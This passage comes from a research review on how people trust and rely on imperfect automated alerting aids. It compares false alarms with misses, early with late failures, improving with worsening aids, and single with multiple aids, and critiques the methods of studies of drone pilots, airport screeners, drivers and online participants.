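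Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the false-alarm group responded more slowly than the others, but responses might have been slower still without the preparation. The explanation deserves more weight than they give it. An alert came on nine trials out of ten, nearly half of the alerts were false, and students had to calculate the safe range afresh each time. Calculating it before the alert would have worsened tracking even for a student who was certain that the aid never missed a failure. Trials without an alert do not settle the matter, because students could not know at the start that none would come. The tracking result is good evidence that false alarms worsen performance while the aid is silent, but weaker evidence that they make people stop trusting the aid's silence.

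As Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also does not prove that people have two separate kinds of trust. A single general trust could drive both behaviours if misses lowered it, but not enough to slow the response to alerts that were always correct.

### Simulated drone flights

Earlier experiments in the same laboratory had seemed more consistent with Meyer's prediction. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two simulations with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a drone through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems with an alerting aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance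 and reliance during silence were relatively independent.

Dixon and colleagues later argued that false alarms had appeared to affect both behaviours in these flights, but that the second-task measures were not sensitive enough to establish this. Participants in the drone studies typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind. Their gauges also had green and red zones readable at a glance, so checking an alert, or preparing to check one, took very little effort.

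In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with 39 student pilots and recorded where they looked. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One aid produced three false alarms and one miss, and another produced three misses and one false alarm. The experimenters called both aids 60% reliable, apparently by counting four errors against ten failures. The looking times in the table come from quiet stretches of flight, and "busy" means the pilot was inspecting a target when the failure or alert occurred.

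| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at system gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time looking at target-search window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay from alert to first look at gauges, busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| System failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

With the miss-prone aid, pilots behaved much as Meyer predicted. They watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid and had less time for the search window. When an alert came, though, they looked as promptly as pilots with the perfect aid. With the false-alarm-prone aid, busy pilots took 11.5 seconds longer to look than with the perfect aid. They then took about 7 seconds more between looking and responding, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking that the alert was true.

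False alarms also changed what pilots did while the aid was silent. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms spent twice as much time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, and Wickens and colleagues suspect general distrust was the reason. Preparing for the next alert is a less convincing explanation here, because alerts were rare and the gauges needed no calculation. However, the aid's one miss gave pilots some reason to check. The extra checking took little time from the search window. The looking times across the four parts of the display add up to more than 100% in every group, so small differences mean little.

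When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure. The large differences between aids appeared only under high workload, when pilots did worse with either flawed aid than with no aid. Wickens and colleagues estimate that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%. That threshold probably depends on the difficulty of the task, because Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found that a 60% reliable aid still helped when it searched for military targets that were very hard to spot. They also found that performance got worse when participants were told to prioritize the task with a false-alarm-prone aid.

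### Are perfect alerts a special case?

For each flawed aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, either its alerts or its silences were always correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, objected that this might have produced the asymmetry. The objection is most serious for the finding that misses leave compliance intact, because students who know that an aid never gives a false alarm can obey its alerts instantly, however many failures it misses. Misses might still reduce compliance when alerts are right only 90% of the time.

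Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University did a simplified version of baggage screening. Each image showed nine blurred digits for two seconds. Half of the images contained a 3, and the students had to identify these as threats. In the aided trials, a red cue (threat) or a green cue (no threat) appeared two seconds before the image, so the system gave a cue even when it found no threat, instead of staying silent. After every answer, the students learned whether they were right.

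In two groups, red cues were correct 90% of the time, while green cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. In the remaining two groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, while red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Students also completed trials without cues, so the experimenters could measure compliance and reliance as shifts from each person's unaided cut-off.

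The asymmetry persisted. Compliance with red cues did not differ significantly between students whose green cues were right 75% of the time and those whose green cues were right 95% of the time, but reliance on green cues depended on how accurate the red ones were. Students used the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time but showed no sign of using them when red cues were right 75% of the time, even though green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups.

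This also weakens several explanations for Dixon and colleagues' result. Every aided image had a cue, so false alarms did not add interruptions. The image came after the cue, so nobody could inspect it in advance. Red and green cues were equally visible and feedback followed every answer, which counts against the simplest salience explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about an aid makes them take precautions when it signals no problem. They also acknowledge that people may pay more attention to alerts, however the alerts are displayed.

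Raising either predictive value from 75% to 95% also raised the aid's overall sensitivity, from a *d′* of 1.93 to 3.03, so students with the less accurate red cues had a worse aid altogether. But overall quality cannot explain the asymmetry, because students with the less accurate green cues had an equally poor aid and their compliance did not fall. A more serious limitation is that each comparison involved 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of green-cue errors on compliance.

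The students' distrust hurt their performance. In their last block of aided trials, those with the poorer aids achieved a *d′* of 1.46, but would have achieved 1.93 by copying the cue. Those with the better aids achieved 2.39 and could have achieved 3.03 the same way.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), the journal version of this research, reports the same pattern in behaviour but no significant cross-effects in participants' subjective estimates. Participants apparently kept the two kinds of signal separate in their stated judgments but not in their decisions.

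*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) tested whether errors change behaviour by changing trust. It used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust having no such role between misses and reliance. In a high-risk group, some components of trust also linked false alarms to reliance. These results fit the idea that false alarms reduce trust in the aid, which then affects how people behave when it is silent. People may respond to misses more directly, by checking more because they know they have to. The link between trust and behaviour in a mediation analysis is correlational, so the results support this account but do not prove it.

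### Baggage screening

If people distrust an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses, the reason may be how much evidence they themselves need before raising an alarm. Some screeners call for a search on slight evidence, and others only when they are nearly sure. Those who wait until they are nearly sure will often disagree with an aid that raises many alarms, and may reject it for that reason. Screeners who would rather raise too many alarms than too few would then dislike an aid that misses targets.

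Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested this idea with a simulated screening task. A points system encouraged participants to report targets readily, reluctantly or without bias. They worked alone or with an aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, whichever bias the points encouraged. They showed no sign of preferring an aid whose bias matched their own. Speed and accuracy together did not show a general asymmetry between false alarms and misses, although the experiment was designed to replicate one.

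Real baggage scanners can also mark the wrong place. An explosives detector draws a red frame around a suspicious area of the X-ray image, and the frame may surround a harmless object while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call this a miscue in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed results from 99, excluding those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete trials.

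The screeners inspected 534 bags, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. In every group, the aid framed 48 of the bombs correctly and drew 32 wrong frames. In one group, all the wrong frames were false alarms on bags with nothing prohibited in them; in another, all were miscues on bags with guns or knives; and in a third, there were 16 of each. In all three groups, the aid's reliability was 91% and 60% of its alerts were correct, so the groups differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

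Screeners in both groups that had miscues missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. Bomb detection stayed between 90% and 93%. Trust ratings averaged about 3 out of 7 in every group, so screeners with miscues did not report less trust in the aid, even though it was causing them to miss knives.

A miscue may end the search too early, because the screener deals with the framed object and moves on. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the mixed group had only eight knives with miscues, half as many as the group that saw only miscues, yet detected knives no better. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to look for another item whenever a frame was wrong. In the mixed group, a wrong frame could equally mean that the bag was safe.

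Compliance with wrong frames was lowest in the miscue-only group, but this may not mean that these screeners were the most sceptical. Huegli and colleagues counted a response as compliant only if the screener marked the framed object as the threat. A screener who had found the gun or knife would normally mark that instead, so the way compliance was measured partly explains the lower figure. No group had an aid with more misses, so the study compares two kinds of wrong alert rather than false alarms with misses. It does show that aids with identical predictive values can still differ in a way that matters for safety.

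### Where false alarms were not worse

The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is fairly consistent. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, in *Understanding reliance on automation*, found the same with a simulated harvester. It is much less settled whether false alarms do more damage overall than misses.

Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their cockpit traffic alerts between two experiments, changing the ratio of false alarms to misses from 1:1 to 4:1. Compliance fell, but pilots tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses are costly. The comparison is between separate experiments, so differences between the pilots may have contributed. In a dissertation, Colcombe found the opposite for the second task, with higher false-alarm rates leading to worse tracking and less accurate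 working memory.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. Performance tended to be worse when the aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies differed in how many alerts were wrong and in whether silence became more trustworthy in exchange. Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold made alerts only slightly less likely to be correct and silence considerably more likely to be correct, which gave their pilots good reason to check less. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false-alarm aid's alerts were correct only 56% of the time, and its silences were no more trustworthy than the perfect aid's. Designers who lower a threshold usually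 make a trade like Wickens and Colcombe's, accepting less reliable alerts for more reliable silence.

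## Early, late, clustered and gradual failures

It is not obvious whether false alarms and misses do more harm early or late in an aid's use. Early errors may give a pilot a poor opinion of a warning light before it has ever been useful, but late ones may surprise a pilot who has come to rely on it.

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, complained that most experiments on reliability report only the average error rate over a session. He considered Wickens and Xu's suggestion that an aid's first failure lowers trust and reliance more than later ones do, because the operator did not expect it. There was little evidence for this "first failure effect", and at least one experiment contradicted it. Data from Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant offered some support. As Sanchez read them, a failure after a run of good trials reduced trust sharply, while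 a failure among other failures had little effect.

### Eleven errors in an hour of harvesting

The dissertation contains the full account of the harvester experiment that Sanchez and colleagues later published as an article. Participants drove a simulated combine harvester for an hour. When a collision warning detected a deer, it turned red, and the participant had 15 seconds to press a key to steer around the animal. Participants could see ahead only while holding down the space bar. They also had to use the arrow keys to push back a small square that kept drifting towards the edge of a box. Only one key worked at a time, so they couldn't look ahead and move the square at the same time.

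A participant who accepted a miss hit the deer and lost an acre of crop. One who obeyed a false alarm also had a collision and lost an acre. These equal penalties avoided a complication in many comparisons of false alarms with misses, where one error usually has a larger penalty than the other. Participants also lost an acre for every 15 seconds the square spent at the edge.

The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds. The warning was wrong in 11 of them, so it was 95.4% reliable. Each participant met either ten false alarms and one miss, or ten misses and one false alarm. The errors occurred throughout the hour for some participants, and only in the first half or only in the second half for others. Sixty students and 60 people aged 65 to 75 took part, with ten people in each combination of age group, main error type and timing.

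Participants rated their trust and estimated the aid's reliability once, at the end. Those whose aid made all its errors in the second half trusted it less than either of the other groups did, and on average they gave lower estimates of its reliability. The effect on trust was large, accounting for about 30% of the variance.

Sanchez attributes this mainly to recency, since people may judge an aid by what it did last. But the timing of the last error cannot be the whole explanation, because it came at minute 58 for both the second-half group and participants with errors throughout the hour, who trusted the aid more. The second-half group saw all 11 errors in the last 30 minutes, so its recent experience was worse. It had also received half an hour of perfect warnings, which Sanchez acknowledges may have raised its expectations. The design does not separate these two explanations.

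The groups' order on reliance differed from their order on trust. Sanchez measured reliance by whether participants looked out at least once in each 15-second period. Participants whose automation made errors throughout the hour looked out more than those whose automation made errors only in the first half, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The effect of error timing on looking out also depended on whether the errors were mostly false alarms or misses.

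Older participants trusted the aid more than students did, except when the errors came in the second half. The older participants' estimates of its reliability also fell in that condition, while the students' estimates hardly varied with timing. By contrast, *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found that younger adults lost more trust than older adults after failures. Both results could be right, because the driving study compared reliable cars with unreliable ones, while the harvester experiment held the number of errors constant. They do not support a general rule that one age group is more sensitive to errors.

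Sanchez also tested 20 young men who had driven farm vehicles. The warning system made errors throughout the hour for all of them. They checked its alarms more often than the students did, but their trust was no different. Experience with real harvesters may have made them more careful. They may also have checked more because they came from a different part of the country, were all men or used a laptop instead of a desktop computer.

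### What the averages hid

Participants with mostly misses looked out more while the warning was silent, whereas those with mostly false alarms looked out more during alarms. Averaged over the hour, the group with mostly misses looked out more, but the warning was silent about three-quarters of the time, so the average mostly reflects behaviour during silence and doesn't show that misses simply reduce reliance more. In an earlier experiment by Johnson, younger adults showed no overall difference between error types, but when Sanchez plotted their checks over time, the same two patterns seemed to appear.

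Sanchez then plotted the share of participants who looked out in each period. At the start, almost everyone checked everything. Among students with false alarms spread through the hour, the share who looked out during silence fell to about a fifth within 30 minutes, according to the fitted lines. About two-thirds of students with misses were still looking out during silence at the end.

Students took longer to change their response to alarms. After half an hour, roughly three-quarters of both groups still checked when the warning turned red, so an experiment that ended then would not have found the later difference between them. By the end, about one in ten of the miss group were checking, compared with about four-fifths of the false-alarm group.

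The students' habits also made sense given what they stood to lose by looking or not looking. In the miss condition, there was a deer in about 5% of silent periods, so a student who never looked would have lost about 0.05 acres per period. An average look lasted 0.87 seconds, which would lose at most 0.06 acres if the square sat at the edge the whole time, and usually much less. In the condition where most errors were false alarms, there was a deer in only one silent period in 180, so looking was rarely worthwhile, but a sixth of the alarms were false, so those were worth checking. None of the students knew these numbers in advance, so they seem to have worked out roughly the right policy from experience.

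Sanchez expected participants to learn faster when the errors came close together, but they did not. Students who encountered all the misses in the first half hour still checked most alarms during that time. They did not begin to accept alarms without checking them until the second half, when the aid made no errors.

Each of these lines represents ten people, so three or four people could shift a line substantially. The statistical tests also treated each 15-second period as a separate observation, which overstates how certain the differences are. The main pattern is still credible because it also appears in the full sample of 120, where the tests compared people rather than periods.

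However, the experiment is a weak test of the first failure effect. The instructions described the aid as "very reliable, but not perfect", and the training session included a false alarm and a miss, so all participants had encountered failures before the measured hour.

### Why studies disagree about early and late failures

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, describe two earlier studies of automation outside cars that disagreed on whether early or late failures are more damaging. One used a questionnaire after the session and found late failures worse. The other added up ratings collected during the session and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that both findings resulted from the studies' methods.

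A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an operator rates trust ten times on a 7-point scale. Each failure lowers trust from 6 to 3, and trust then rises by one point per rating until it is back at 6.

| | Failure before rating 3 | Failure before rating 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 |
| Immediate drop | 3 points | 3 points |
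| Average rating | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Final rating | 6 | 3 |

The operator reacts identically to both failures. The average makes the early failure look worse because it includes the slow recovery, while the session ends before the operator can recover from the late failure. The final rating makes the late failure look worse because the operator has had less time to recover from it. Only the immediate drop is unaffected by the time left for recovery. Sanchez's trust ratings are final ratings, so they cannot show whether late errors reduce trust more or their effects have had less time to wear off.

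### Failures in cars that drive themselves

Ebinger and colleagues directly compared the immediate drop in a simulator study of 40 drivers. The simulated car had conditional driving automation, which means it drove itself for stretches while the driver could do something else but had to be ready to take over. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the video and the road.

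Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes on the same 33-kilometre stretch of motorway. The first had low risk and the second high risk. In the third, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. For half of the drivers, this happened at 4.3 and 9.4 kilometres, and for the other half at 21.6 and 26.7 kilometres.

Trust fell after the first swerve in the early-failure group. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, it was already rising significantly. It kept rising over the next two ratings and had recovered fully by the end of the drive. Drivers also watched the road more when the failure began and returned to the video when it was over. Their monitoring rose and fell about equally quickly, whereas trust took longer to recover than to fall.

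This pattern resembles the one that Lee and Moray's equation produces after a one-off fault. It also gives some support to the first failure effect, because the second swerve seems to have reduced trust less than the first, although it was just as severe. Drivers may have learned from the first swerve that the car would correct itself, which would have made the second more familiar.

The timing of a failure made no detectable difference to trust. Early failures lowered trust by an average of 30.9% from the rating just before, and late failures lowered it by 34.6%. Each group had 20 drivers, whose reactions varied widely, so the experiment rules out a very large effect of timing but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from early failures lowering trust by about 12 percentage points more than late ones to late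 failures lowering it by about 19 points more.

The early failure also came only after each driver had spent half an hour in automated cars, in addition to a practice drive. Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but people may carry their opinion of one version over to the next. The experiment therefore does not test failures that come while people are still forming a first impression.

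The first two drives show how much the circumstances can matter. The table gives the averages.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust, takeovers and monitoring all changed as expected. But the high-risk drive combined heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves within the lane and a threat to withhold half of the driver's pay. The swerves made the automation itself look worse, so drivers probably lost some trust because of how it performed and not because of the danger. The high-risk drive also always came second. Risk and failure timing varied in separate drives, so the experiment cannot show whether a failure's timing matters more when the risk is high.

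A driving study in Jieun Lee's dissertation used partial automation, which the driver has to supervise constantly. It varied the type of failure and what drivers were told beforehand, and compared their trust before a failure, after it and after a further drive. Lee concluded that drivers cared more about whether a failure created a critical risk than about its type. Trust lowered by a failure could recover with later error-free driving. The study did not vary when failures happened, but its recovery result agrees with that of Ebinger and colleagues.

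### Aids that slowly get better or worse

A swerving car fails and recovers abruptly, but other aids change gradually. A sensor may drift further out of adjustment every month, while an aid based on machine learning may improve as it collects more examples. The improving aid is a harder test of first impressions, because people start using it when it is at its worst and have to revise a low opinion later.

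In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied both directions with an online task. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer before the pattern appeared. Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials. They knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between blocks, but received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

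The aid's reliability rose by 10 percentage points per block from 50% to 100% for 53 participants, and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. Trust in the worsening aid started high and stayed high for a while before falling. Trust in the improving aid also fell until its reliability reached 100%.

An aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, so Rittenberg and colleagues ran a second experiment with an aid that started out more reliable. It was 70% reliable in the first block, reached 100% in the fourth and stayed there. Trust among the 49 new participants rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an improving aid only once it is reasonably reliable, at around 70%.

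That advice may be sound, but the comparison behind it has a weakness. The participants who started at 70% were a separate sample, recruited later. In the first block they trusted their aid less than the earlier participants had trusted one that performed at chance, so reliability can't explain the difference. The later group may have been more sceptical from the start, which would have left more room for their trust to rise.

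In the first experiment, participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both groups, so people did better with the improving aid even though they trusted it less. In the group that started at 70%, trust rose but accuracy only fluctuated between 80% and 85%.

### When dependence changes and trust does not

Accuracy only indirectly shows how much people use an aid, so Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the first experiment with a direct measure in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. The researchers measured dependence by the switch fraction, which is how often participants changed to the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it. They recruited 139 people online and excluded those whose own answers were less than 56.7% correct, which left 80.

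The switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 points per block with the worsening one. Neither trend was clearly significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Trust did not change in either group or differ between the groups. Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability closely. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

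Oddly, people without feedback adjust their behaviour to an aid's reliability but not their trust. Both results could arise even if participants never noticed that the aid had changed. People tend to be less sure of wrong answers than of right ones, so they probably switch to the aid's answer more readily when their first answer was wrong. As the aid improves, they are wrong in a growing share of their disagreements with it, and in all of them when the aid is perfect. They would therefore switch in a larger share of disagreements without trusting the aid more.

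The table gives this calculation for a hypothetical participant who is right 70% of the time unaided and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's. When the two disagree, the participant switches to the aid's answer with a fixed probability of 50% if the participant's first answer was wrong and 35% if it was right.

| Aid's reliability | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the first answer | 50% | 58% | 70% |
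| Switch fraction | 40% | 43% | 50% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65% | 73% | 85% |

The invented participant does not adapt at all, yet the switch fraction rises by about 10 points, the same as an increase of 2 points per block over five steps, and final accuracy rises by 20 points. Both would fall if the aid worsened. Holland and colleagues' switch fraction combines disagreements in which the person was right with those in which the aid was right, so it cannot distinguish this pattern from a real change in willingness to follow advice. The experiment is good evidence that people kept using the aid, but weaker evidence that they depended on it more as it improved.

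The same example suggests why trust responds so poorly to reliability. Without feedback, people can judge the aid only by how often it agrees with them. Agreement rises from 50% to only 70% as the aid goes from useless to perfect. A participant who trusts their own eyes will conclude that a perfect aid is wrong on three trials in ten. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 90%, a much clearer signal. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust followed reliability more closely in participants who were more confident in their own ability, although more confident participants are not necessarily more skilled.

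### Adding feedback

Feedback should help if people could not tell how good the aid was. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave 80 new participants the correct answer after every trial in an otherwise similar task. The aid's accuracy went from 50% to 100% for one group and from 100% to 50% for the other.

Trust still did not follow reliability. It did not change significantly between blocks in either group, even though the aid went from perfect to chance level for one group and from chance level to perfect for the other. Participants who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who began with the chance-level aid.

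This is the strongest evidence here for a lasting first impression, since participants had everything they needed to correct it. The impression may also have affected behaviour. Accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability in both groups, but more closely in the group that began with the perfect aid. The more often people follow an aid, the more their accuracy depends on it, so this group probably followed the advice more. Practice cannot explain the difference, because it would have helped most in the later blocks and so strengthened the link in the other group.

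The evidence is weaker than it appears from the reported statistics. The test of the difference in trust appears to treat repeated ratings by the same 80 people as independent. Holland and Neyedli also did not record participants' own answers before they received the advice, so the difference in reliance is inferred from accuracy.

### Do early failures do lasting harm?

The experiments differ in how bad the start was and in whether participants could see the errors.

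| | Errors at the start | Could participants see them? | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez, errors in first half | 11 in half an hour | Yes | Higher than when errors came late |
| Ebinger and colleagues, early failure | 2 swerves in five minutes | Yes | Recovered fully |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, from 50% | About 25 in 50 trials | No | Fell while the aid improved |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, from 70% | About 15 in 50 trials | No | Rose, then levelled off |
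| Holland and colleagues, from 50% | About 25 in 50 trials | No | Same as with a perfect start |
| Holland and Neyedli, from 50% | About 25 in 50 trials | Yes | Stayed lower than with a perfect start |

Early failures do not always do lasting harm. Drivers forgave two alarming swerves within minutes, and people who encountered all the harvester's errors early ended with more trust than those who encountered them late. Trust may not recover if an aid is nearly useless for a long time at the start, but the evidence for this is mixed. Holland and colleagues found no difference in trust between people who started with an aid no more accurate than a coin toss and people who started with a perfect one.

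Differences in starting reliability probably explain much of the disagreement. The harvester's warning was right about 91% of the time even in the half hour that contained all its errors, so those errors were exceptions to a good record. Users of an aid that starts at 50% have no such record to go on, so they may reasonably decide to ignore it and then have little reason to notice when it improves. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that a failure changes trust more than a success does, so 25 early errors could take a long time to offset.

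Visibility also seems important, but feedback alone does not produce recovery. A driver sees the car swerve and then hold its lane. Participants in Holland and Neyedli's experiment also learned the outcome of every trial, yet their trust did not change. One difference may be that a swerve has a clear beginning and end, whereas an aid that improves from 60% to 70% accuracy makes one fewer error in every ten trials, and a participant would have to count errors to notice.

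Differences in stakes could explain why drivers kept count of failures and online participants did not. An unintended lane change could cause a crash, and the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study watched the road more when the risk seemed higher. For online participants, a wrong answer about coloured squares at worst reduced the chance of a bonus of a few dollars. People with little to lose may form an opinion of the aid in the first few minutes and not bother to revise it. Jieun Lee's finding about critical risk fits this explanation, but none of these studies varied both the stakes and the timing of failures.

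People also form opinions on very little evidence. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that participants in a virtual-reality task judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough trials to do so. Ten trials, the interval between trust ratings in the colour task, are far too few. An aid that is right half the time has a 17% chance of being right on at least seven of its first ten trials, so some participants who started with a 50% reliable aid will have seen one that looked decent, and others one that looked terrible. Unless a study has many participants, this chance variation could affect its result.

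The number of trials also affects recovery. Sanchez's students with a miss-prone aid took half an hour to stop checking its alarms. In the colour task, the group that started at 50% had a perfect aid for only the last 50 of 300 trials, which may have been too few to change their minds. The group that started at 70% had a perfect aid for 150 trials. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of trials with the perfect aid and test them again on another day to see whether the first impression lasted.

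## One faulty aid among several

When one aid among several goes wrong, operators may show component-specific trust or system-wide trust. A pilot with component-specific trust judges each warning light by its own record, so the ice light's errors don't affect reliance on the fuel light. A pilot with system-wide trust treats the lights as one system, so the same errors also reduce reliance on the fuel light, even if it has never been wrong. This effect on the working aid is called spillover. Although both terms refer to trust, researchers use them to predict behaviour as well as attitudes.

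Experimenters test for spillover by keeping one aid's reliability fixed and varying another's. If reliance on the unchanged aid shifts, the other aid probably caused the shift. The invented figures below give the share of alerts that pilots act on without checking. The fuel light is always 95% reliable, while the ice light is 95% reliable for one group of pilots and 70% for another.

| | Fuel light, beside a good ice light | Fuel light, beside a faulty ice light | Faulty ice light |
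|---|---|---|---|
| Component-specific trust | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Partial spillover | 90% | 82% | 68% |
| Complete system-wide trust | 90% | 75% | 75% |

Partial spillover is visible only when we compare the second group with the pilots who have two good lights. With partial spillover, pilots in the second group still act on 82% of fuel alerts and only 68% of ice alerts, so comparing the two lights within that group makes it look as if they judge each light on its own performance.

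### Gauges in a simulated flight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants tracked a moving target in a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, which is the complete form of system-wide trust. The journal article *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) appears to report the same experiment, so the two count as one result.

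With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two later experiments in which it made up a smaller share. Rice and Geels used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight. In the eight-gauge experiment, one gauge had an aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Spillover still occurred in both experiments, and in the eight-gauge experiment it was stronger for false alarms than for misses.

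If operators averaged the aids' reliabilities, one 70% reliable aid among otherwise perfect ones would make a set of two seem 85% reliable, a set of four 92.5% and a set of eight about 96%. Spillover should then shrink as perfect aids are added. Finding it with eight gauges means either that operators gave the faulty aid more weight than the others or that the experiment's larger sample made a small effect detectable.

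Operators may also rely less on the other aids for reasons besides distrust. An operator who has to keep checking one gauge can look at the gauge next to it with almost no extra effort. That operator would depend less on the second gauge's aid without trusting it any less.

In Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant, by contrast, operators had three automatic controllers, and their trust in one could change without affecting their trust in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that these operators used the plant over several days, whereas most experiments that found spillover were short. Many of those experiments also imposed time pressure or a second task, which may leave people little opportunity to treat each aid separately. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody had tested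 either.

### Two aids in a search of a building

*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) describes a much larger experiment, with 329 participants. They watched two video feeds from a search of an office building and had to report whether each five-second clip contained a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or nothing. Each feed had its own aid, which recommended an answer that the participant could accept or ignore. The session lasted about ten minutes, with 60 clips per feed.

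The aids were 75% or 95% reliable. Ross chose these levels because people in an earlier experiment had been right about 82% of the time without an aid, so a 75% aid was worse than a typical participant and a 95% aid was better. Each participant had two good aids, two poor ones or one of each. Ross did not tell them how reliable the aids were. The table gives average trust on a 9-point scale and reliance as an agreement fraction.

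| | Companion equally reliable | Companion of the other reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 95% aid | 7.07 | 6.84 |
| Trust in the 75% aid | 5.59 | 6.03 |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 85% | 83% |
| Agreement with the 75% aid | 77% | 77% |

Having a poor companion reduced reliance on the good aid by only 2 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. Trust in the good aid did not fall significantly. A good companion raised trust in the poor aid but did not increase reliance on it, as it would have if trust were completely system-wide.

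Participants with one good aid and one poor aid agreed with the good one on 83% of clips and the poor one on 77%. This gap does not show that they told the aids apart, because even someone who ignored both would agree more often with the more reliable one. A person who is right on 82% of clips without help would agree with a 95% reliable aid on about 78% of clips and with a 75% reliable aid on about 62%, leaving out clips where the person and the aid make the same mistake. The trust ratings are better evidence that participants told the aids apart, since they rated the good aid significantly higher.

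Trust and reliance also changed differently. Ross suggests that participants may have been more cautious in their actions than in their words, or that seeing the aids perform differently made it easier to disagree with both. The timing of the measurements may also have mattered, because participants rated their trust once, at the end, whereas their agreement was measured on every clip.

Ross also used the difficulty of the clip as a measure of how noticeable an error was. After an aid made a mistake on an easy clip, people were less likely to accept its next recommendation, which was always correct, than after a mistake on a hard clip. A programming error limited this analysis to the 75% reliable aids. Obvious errors may also spill over more to the companion aid, but the analysis did not test this because it covered only the aid that had made the mistake.

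### Making the aids look or sound different

If spillover occurs because people lump similar aids together, making the aids look different should reduce it. Ross told some participants that their two aids were robots of the same type, some that they were different robots, and some that they were students. A computer generated all the recommendations. Ross expected the most spillover between the matching robots and the least between the students.

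| Trust in the 95% aid | With a 95% companion | With a 75% companion |
|---|---|---|
| Robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 |
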